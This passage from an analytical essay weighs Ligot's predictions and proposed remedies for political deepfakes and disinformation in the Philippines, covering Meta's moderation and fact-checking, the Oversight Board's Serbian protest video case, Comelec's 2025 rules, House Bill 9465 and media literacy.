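Ligot had moved closer to this view by the end of the year. According to Rappler, he still called deepfakes a present operational threat at the November lecture, but he also stressed the reach of paid disinformation. On 22 December, in *The Real Threat to Markets Isn’t Misinformation, It’s the Business of Disinformation*, Ligot (2025) named "engineered influence operations" as the real threat. He listed AI-generated narratives alongside troll networks, paid actors and PR firms posing as grassroots opinion. He doesn't return to his 2024 forecast in any of these pieces, so he has changed his emphasis but hasn't retracted anything.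 The change brings him nearer to what researchers such as Jonathan Corpus Ong had been saying since 2018.

### Do people now doubt real evidence?

If voters distrusted every video, a fake video of a bribe could not ruin a candidate. But widespread distrust and damaging fakes can coexist if people are selective, believing the videos that suit them and dismissing the rest as AI. In VERA Files' *Disinformation to surge as warring political factions brace for 2028 presidential race* (2026), the editor Tress Martelino-Reyes describes audiences in much this way, saying that people "believe you whether what you say is true or not", provided that it resonates with them.

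There is little evidence on the liar's dividend in the Philippines. *Filipino concern over online disinformation hits record high* (Chua, 2025) reports that concern about false content online reached 67% in early 2025, but people who worry about fakes can still judge real footage correctly. The Tsek.ph count isn't evidence of the liar's dividend either, because it includes only altered material, and the liar's dividend concerns authentic material that someone calls fake.

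An American study suggests that Ligot went too far. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 adults, who read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw the politician dismiss the reports as misinformation. The denial won back some support when the report was in text but largely failed when it was on video. The experiments took place before realistic video generators were widely available, so the result could be different now.

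When a fake drug video of Marcos came out, government agencies quickly called it fake. Rodrigo Duterte, who denied any part in releasing it, said the president should take a drug test anyway to dispel doubts.

### Deepfakes since the midterms

Political deepfakes have continued in 2026. In February, VERA Files' *Video of opposition saying they’ll ‘save PH’ is made with AI* (2026) examined a poor fake of opposition leaders speaking in unison, with distorted faces and voices that sounded nothing like theirs. Another of its fact-checks, *Video of Marcos saying he has a lot of dogs in Congress*, found that a clip of the president boasting about his loyal followers was probably a deepfake too.

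Better fakes are harder for tools to detect, as Ligot predicted. For VERA Files' *Video of Vico Sotto promoting investment program AI-manipulated*, analysts ran a scam video of the Pasig mayor through several tools. One flagged nearly the whole soundtrack as AI-generated, another flagged only some segments, and a video detector found possible signs of tampering in a few frames. The lip-synching was good, but the robotic delivery helped show that the video was fake.

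His original chain holds best for fraud, because a scam only works if the victim believes it, whereas a partisan who shares a flattering clip of schoolboys loses nothing if it turns out to be AI-generated. Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*, describes a scam in which a fake version of Singapore's prime minister joined a Zoom call and helped cheat a man out of US$3.8 million.

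The country has had no new nationwide vote on which to test the forecast. Village and youth elections were due on 2 November 2026, but a new law moved them to 2028, the year of the next presidential election. By October, VERA Files' *SC did NOT junk law resetting BSKE to 2028* (2026) had corrected a false claim, posted by at least two Facebook users, that the Supreme Court had thrown out the law.

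## What does he ask of platforms, lawmakers and voters, and would it work?

Ligot's fullest list of remedies is in his column on election deepfakes, probably from late 2024. He wanted social media companies to invest in detection, remove deepfakes promptly, work closely with independent fact-checkers, and tell users why they had flagged or removed a post. He wanted governments to pass laws against deepfakes, especially in elections, with penalties severe enough to deter people. He also wanted media literacy programmes for voters. In interviews and talks, he has asked civic groups to teach people about deepfakes and journalists to train in AI.

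### Faster removal

Platforms promised to remove false content before the 2022 election, but disinformation campaigns continued. In *Social media giants' 'fake news' policies failed to prevent disinformation*, Chi describes a 2023 report on the platforms' record by DigitalReach, a digital rights organisation. Accounts in a network reposted each other's material, so a video that disappeared from one platform could soon reappear on another. Fact-checkers had to debunk the same claims repeatedly as they returned in memes and short videos.

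Some of this supports Ligot. Researchers sent YouTube a list of videos and channels that distorted the Marcos family's history, and its executives never got back to them, so YouTube hadn't tried prompt removal. But faster removal would have done nothing about the clips that presented Marcos as a loving family man, because they contained no outright falsehood. DigitalReach accepts that removing them could harm free expression. It also says that Marcos very likely wouldn't have won without "his weaponization of social media", but that is hard to show because he had an early lead in the polls.

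Paid advertising had a similar gap in 2025. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ), on whose board Ligot has served, identified over a hundred Facebook pages that posed as news outlets and ran political advertisements. The pages paid Meta more than 48 million pesos from January to March, nearly twice what the candidate Camille Villar spent on Facebook advertisements over three months. The beneficiaries included Senator Francis Tolentino and Makati mayor Abby Binay, both Senate candidates.

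PCIJ could add up the spending because Meta publishes its advertising records. The names in those records were less useful. Some of the listed page owners didn't know that anyone had used their contact details, and others denied any political connection.

A deepfake detector wouldn't help here, because the deception is about who is speaking. Meta could check who is paying for a political advertisement before running it, but Ligot's 2024 list doesn't include that. At the November 2025 lecture he argued for limiting the reach of coordinated falsehoods. That comes closer to addressing the problem, but it would still miss a page that promotes a candidate without making false claims.

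Prompt removal also raises the question of who gets to ask for it. On 10 April 2026, during an oil crisis, the government told Meta to take down "false, misleading, and panic-inducing" posts immediately. According to The Global Filipino Magazine's *Meta tells Philippine gov’t it has 40,000 people and $30B fighting misinformation*, Meta replied that more government agencies have direct access to its reporting channel in the Philippines than in any other country. If a post they flag doesn't break Meta's own rules, the company reviews it under local law and then human rights standards. Officials found this insufficient and threatened a crackdown, according to Manila Bulletin's *The Philippine government seeks concrete action from Meta on disinformation* (2026).

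If Meta removed whatever officials flagged, those officials could suppress criticism of how they were handling the crisis. Ligot's demand for independent fact-checkers offers some protection, because people outside the government would have a say in what is false.

### The Serbian protest video

A few days after Rodrigo Duterte's arrest in March 2025, a Facebook user reshared a video of what looked like a rally for him in the Netherlands. The footage came from an unrelated protest in Serbia, and the crowd was carrying a Serbian flag. To make the shallowfake, someone had added the caption "Netherland", the patriotic Filipino song "Bayan Ko" and chants of "Duterte!" The original post drew about 100,000 views.

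Meta's software flagged the video as possible misinformation, temporarily lowered it in feeds outside the United States and put it in a queue for fact-checkers, who never reached it. The case went to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions. The board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* explains why the video went unrated. Philippine fact-checkers had already rated similar videos false, but Meta automatically extends a rating only to identical or nearly identical copies. The rated versions didn't include the song "Bayan Ko", so adding it helped this video avoid the same rating. Posts also drop out of the queue after seven days.

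In November 2025 the Board agreed with Meta that the post should stay up. Meta removes political misinformation only if it could contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with voting, for example by giving a false polling date. Ligot's imagined video of a politician taking a bribe would probably stay up under the same rule.

The Board did think Meta should have added its "High-Risk" label, which warns people that a post may have been digitally altered when they try to reshare it. Meta replied that it uses this label sparingly, close to critical events such as elections, and that the midterms were still two months away, which left time for others to correct the video. The Board considered the arrest of a former president a critical event in its own right.

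The Oversight Board recommended that Meta explain its labels publicly and give fact-checkers a separate queue for posts resembling ones they have already checked. Meta said in *Protest Footage Paired with Pro-Duterte Chants* (2025) that it would review the recommendations. Looser automatic matching would be riskier than a separate queue, because it could put a "false" label on a post that used the same footage to debunk the claim.

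Ligot's last request to platforms is for clear explanations to users, which would threaten free speech less than removal does. These are overdue, because the Board found that the most detailed account of Meta's labels for manipulated media was in the Board's own decisions. Platforms also need to act quickly, since Meta says a post gets most of its views in the first few days. LENTE's *Comments*, a submission to the Board from a Philippine network of election lawyers, proposes labelling suspect political posts while fact-checkers are still working on them. That would slow the spread of some fakes, but it would also put warnings on true posts that the software had flagged by mistake.

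### Will Meta keep its fact-checkers?

In 2025 Meta replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, in which ordinary users write the corrections. It kept the programme in the Philippines. VERA Files wrote in January 2025 that its agreement with Meta for the year was unchanged, according to Canadian Filipino Net's *News and Views from Manila* (2025). Meta's April 2026 letter to the government still listed independent fact-checkers among its measures.

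Its future is less certain. In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, which Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026) calls a step toward replacing professional fact-checkers there. Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* does not list the Philippines among the test countries.

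Community Notes would be a poor substitute for fact-checking, judging by the American results. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked in the United States since April 2025, and found that only 3.0% carried a note. On X, which has a similar system, the figure was 20.5%. Meta says its notes appear on twice as many posts a day as the old fact-checks did, which could be true despite the 3.0% figure if volunteers mostly correct posts that AFP hasn't checked.

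The Oversight Board advised Meta in March 2026 to exclude countries with a history of coordinated disinformation from its Community Notes rollout or treat them with great caution, according to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*. The Philippines has such a history, and strategists who already hire commenters could also hire people to write notes.

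Ligot asks platforms to work with independent fact-checkers, which Meta already does in the Philippines. More money would help, since fact-checkers told the Board that they were severely short of resources.

### Comelec's rules for 2025

Comelec's chairman, George Garcia, told GMA News Online that he wanted an absolute ban on deepfakes in the campaign, but said in the same interview that there was nothing wrong with using them to improve a candidate's looks. *COMELEC urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content* (Galaura, 2024) reports that lawyers at a Comelec forum in July 2024 preferred other approaches. Ona Caritos, the director of LENTE, argued for disclosure because her group had found that rules on content in other countries led to censorship and abuse. Oliver Xavier Reyes, a law lecturer, argued for regulating platforms because the state would then be regulating a business and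 not a candidate's speech.

The rules that followed, Resolution 11064, rely heavily on disclosure. According to LENTE, they require campaigns to register all official social media accounts and pages and to disclose their use of AI. They also prohibit using digital platforms to disrupt the election or confuse voters.

Congress had not passed a law on deepfakes, so Comelec planned to issue the rules under the Fair Elections Act and its constitutional duty to keep elections honest. Before the rules were released, Garcia said that breaking them should be an election offence punishable by disqualification. He expected legal challenges and said he would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court.

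Arizona State University's *Country Profile*, written by the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, describes how Comelec and two government cybersecurity and technology agencies handled enforcement. They used a commercial monitoring service to find viral falsehoods around election day. The profile says this significantly reduced the spread of harmful narratives, but it gives no figures and relies mainly on interviews with election officials' own AI experts. It does not mention Comelec penalising any candidate over AI.

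The rules are harder to enforce against people who make deepfakes anonymously because, unlike candidates with registered pages, they have no reason to label AI-generated content. LENTE found that in 2022 disinformation was rampant on affiliated pages, usually with fewer than 1,000 followers, rather than on candidates' official pages. Comelec also can't safely punish candidates for every deepfake that helps them, because a rival could make one to get them disqualified.

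### The Digital Media Anti-False Information Act

Criminal penalties like those Ligot wants could apply to people who aren't candidates. On 3 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a far broader measure, House Bill 9465, by 286 votes to three with seven abstentions, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026). The bill's lead author is Sandro Marcos, the House majority leader and the president's eldest son. Ligot called for penalties in October 2025, before this vote, so his call doesn't show that he supports the bill.

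The bill covers people who knowingly create, fund, direct or materially support false information, if they intend to seriously threaten national security or cause "verifiable public harm". They would face six to 12 years in prison and fines of 500,000 to 2 million pesos. The bill also covers undisclosed AI-generated images, video and audio intended to mislead the public. Platforms would have to open local offices, disclose sponsored content and publish transparency reports, according to Manila Bulletin's *House OKs anti-fake news, troll farms bill on 3rd reading* (2026). The largest platforms could pay up to 6% of their annual revenue for grave and repeated violations.

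Supporters say the country needs a law aimed at organised manipulation. The head of the National Bureau of Investigation made a similar case in May, saying existing law let his agents pursue online scams but gave them "no legal basis" to go after troll farms (Escosio, 2026, *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*). Because the bill punishes financing and directing as well as posting, prosecutors could in principle charge the strategist and the client along with the account operators.

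The bill's authors also point to its exemptions for journalism, satire, whistleblowing, academic work and criticism of the government. Sandro Marcos called fears of censorship "actually very valid" but said censorship wasn't the aim, Cepeda reports in *Fake news bill in Philippines* (2026).

Critics doubt that the safeguards would work. Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center told Cepeda that the 2020 Anti-Terrorism Act also required proof of intent, and that prosecutors had still used it against government critics. The test in this bill may be looser than its supporters suggest. Cepeda says a conviction requires actual knowledge that the information is false, but Human Rights Watch's *Philippines* (2026) quotes a version from a week before the final vote that also allows "reckless disregard for its truth". Human Rights Watch warns that the definition of harm includes obstructing essential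 government functions, which officials could stretch to cover criticism of a police operation.

Josalee Deinla, a human rights lawyer, makes a more basic objection in CIVICUS's *Responding to disinformation can’t mean giving the government a mandate* (2026). Most of the exemptions help only after an investigation has begun, so a blogger could face arrest and legal bills before a court considered the exemptions. She also notes that the bill requires government agencies to correct their own misleading statements but sets no penalty if they refuse, while private speakers risk prison.

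Deinla does support regulating political advertising and the systems that amplify content, much as Reyes did in 2024. But Human Rights Watch says that part of the bill would require large platforms to coordinate with the government's technology department on takedown requests, without independent oversight.

The bill went to the Senate, where the responsible committee had no chairman after a leadership change in June. It was still awaiting Senate approval on 2 September 2026. Several rival bills were also pending there, including one that would let a justice department office order takedowns. *More moves to regulate online disinformation* (Chua, 2026) reports that some proposals in Congress would give journalists the maximum penalty for spreading disinformation.

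A law confined to election deepfakes, as Ligot proposed, would threaten less speech than a broader law, because courts would mainly have to decide whether someone had fabricated footage rather than judge every disputed political claim. But such a law would miss shallowfakes, which fact-checkers found more often than deepfakes in the 2025 campaign. It would also deter few people until investigators could identify who makes and pays for deepfakes.

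### Showing voters deepfakes

Ligot told GMA News Online in 2024 that a mass education campaign could build "mental resistance". He said people used to seeing deepfakes would have "a seed of doubt" and be harder to fool. He wanted civic groups to start before the government did and to pay particular attention to young people and the elderly.

A campaign that plants doubt could also speed up the general loss of trust in photos and videos that he predicted in the same interview, and make it easier for liars to dismiss real evidence as fake (the "liar's dividend").

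Whether a course in spotting fakes helps voters depends on how it affects their trust in real footage. In an invented example, a voter watches ten real clips and ten fakes, and believes nine of the real ones and seven of the fakes, so she judges 12 of the 20 correctly. After a good course, she still believes nine real clips but only four fakes, and gets 15 right. After a bad course, she believes six real clips and four fakes, and gets 12 right, the same as before. The two courses would score equally on a test that used only fakes, so an experiment has to include real footage as well.

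Ligot described only the benefit of showing people fakes, and he cited no trial that measured both the benefit and the harm. Showing people deepfakes seems more likely to do harm if nothing else is taught, because they learn that video can be faked but not how to check it. Learning to spot visual flaws will also soon stop being useful if fakes keep improving as Ligot expects.

Teaching people to ask where a clip came from should stay useful longer. The Serbian protest video had no synthetic face to spot, but a viewer who wondered about the flag could have discovered the trick. Comelec's voter education similarly teaches people to use provenance indicators, which are clues to a file's origin, according to Arizona State University's profile.

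General suspicion does the least harm when it is about scams. Scammers used a deepfake of the GMA newsreader Ivan Mayrina to promote necklaces supposedly from Italy, and it drew 1.8 million views. Someone who wrongly distrusts a real necklace advertisement loses very little, but voters who wrongly distrust a real video of a bribe may re-elect the person who took it. Civic groups could therefore encourage blanket doubt about investment offers and teach more careful checking for politics. Neither lesson would do much to stop people from sharing a clip they know is AI-generated because they agree with it, as some did with the clip of the schoolboys.

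Ligot's preference for civic groups makes sense because the Philippine government is itself a party to the political fight. The presidential communications office launched its own campaign against fake news in March 2026, and Duterte's supporters have little reason to trust its lessons.

### Training journalists

At the April 2025 press forum, Ligot said journalists should adopt AI as they had adapted to radio and television. According to ABS-CBN, he mentioned transcription, summaries and translation, and acknowledged that AI was reducing the value of journalists' work. These uses mostly save time and don't teach a reporter to tell whether a recording is real. Detection software doesn't settle that either, since it gave conflicting results on the fake Vico Sotto video.

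Saving time still matters a lot to fact-checkers who can't get through their queue. A tool that transcribed every queued video and grouped those making the same claim could have placed the Serbian footage with the versions they had already rated false. A person could then have confirmed the match in minutes.
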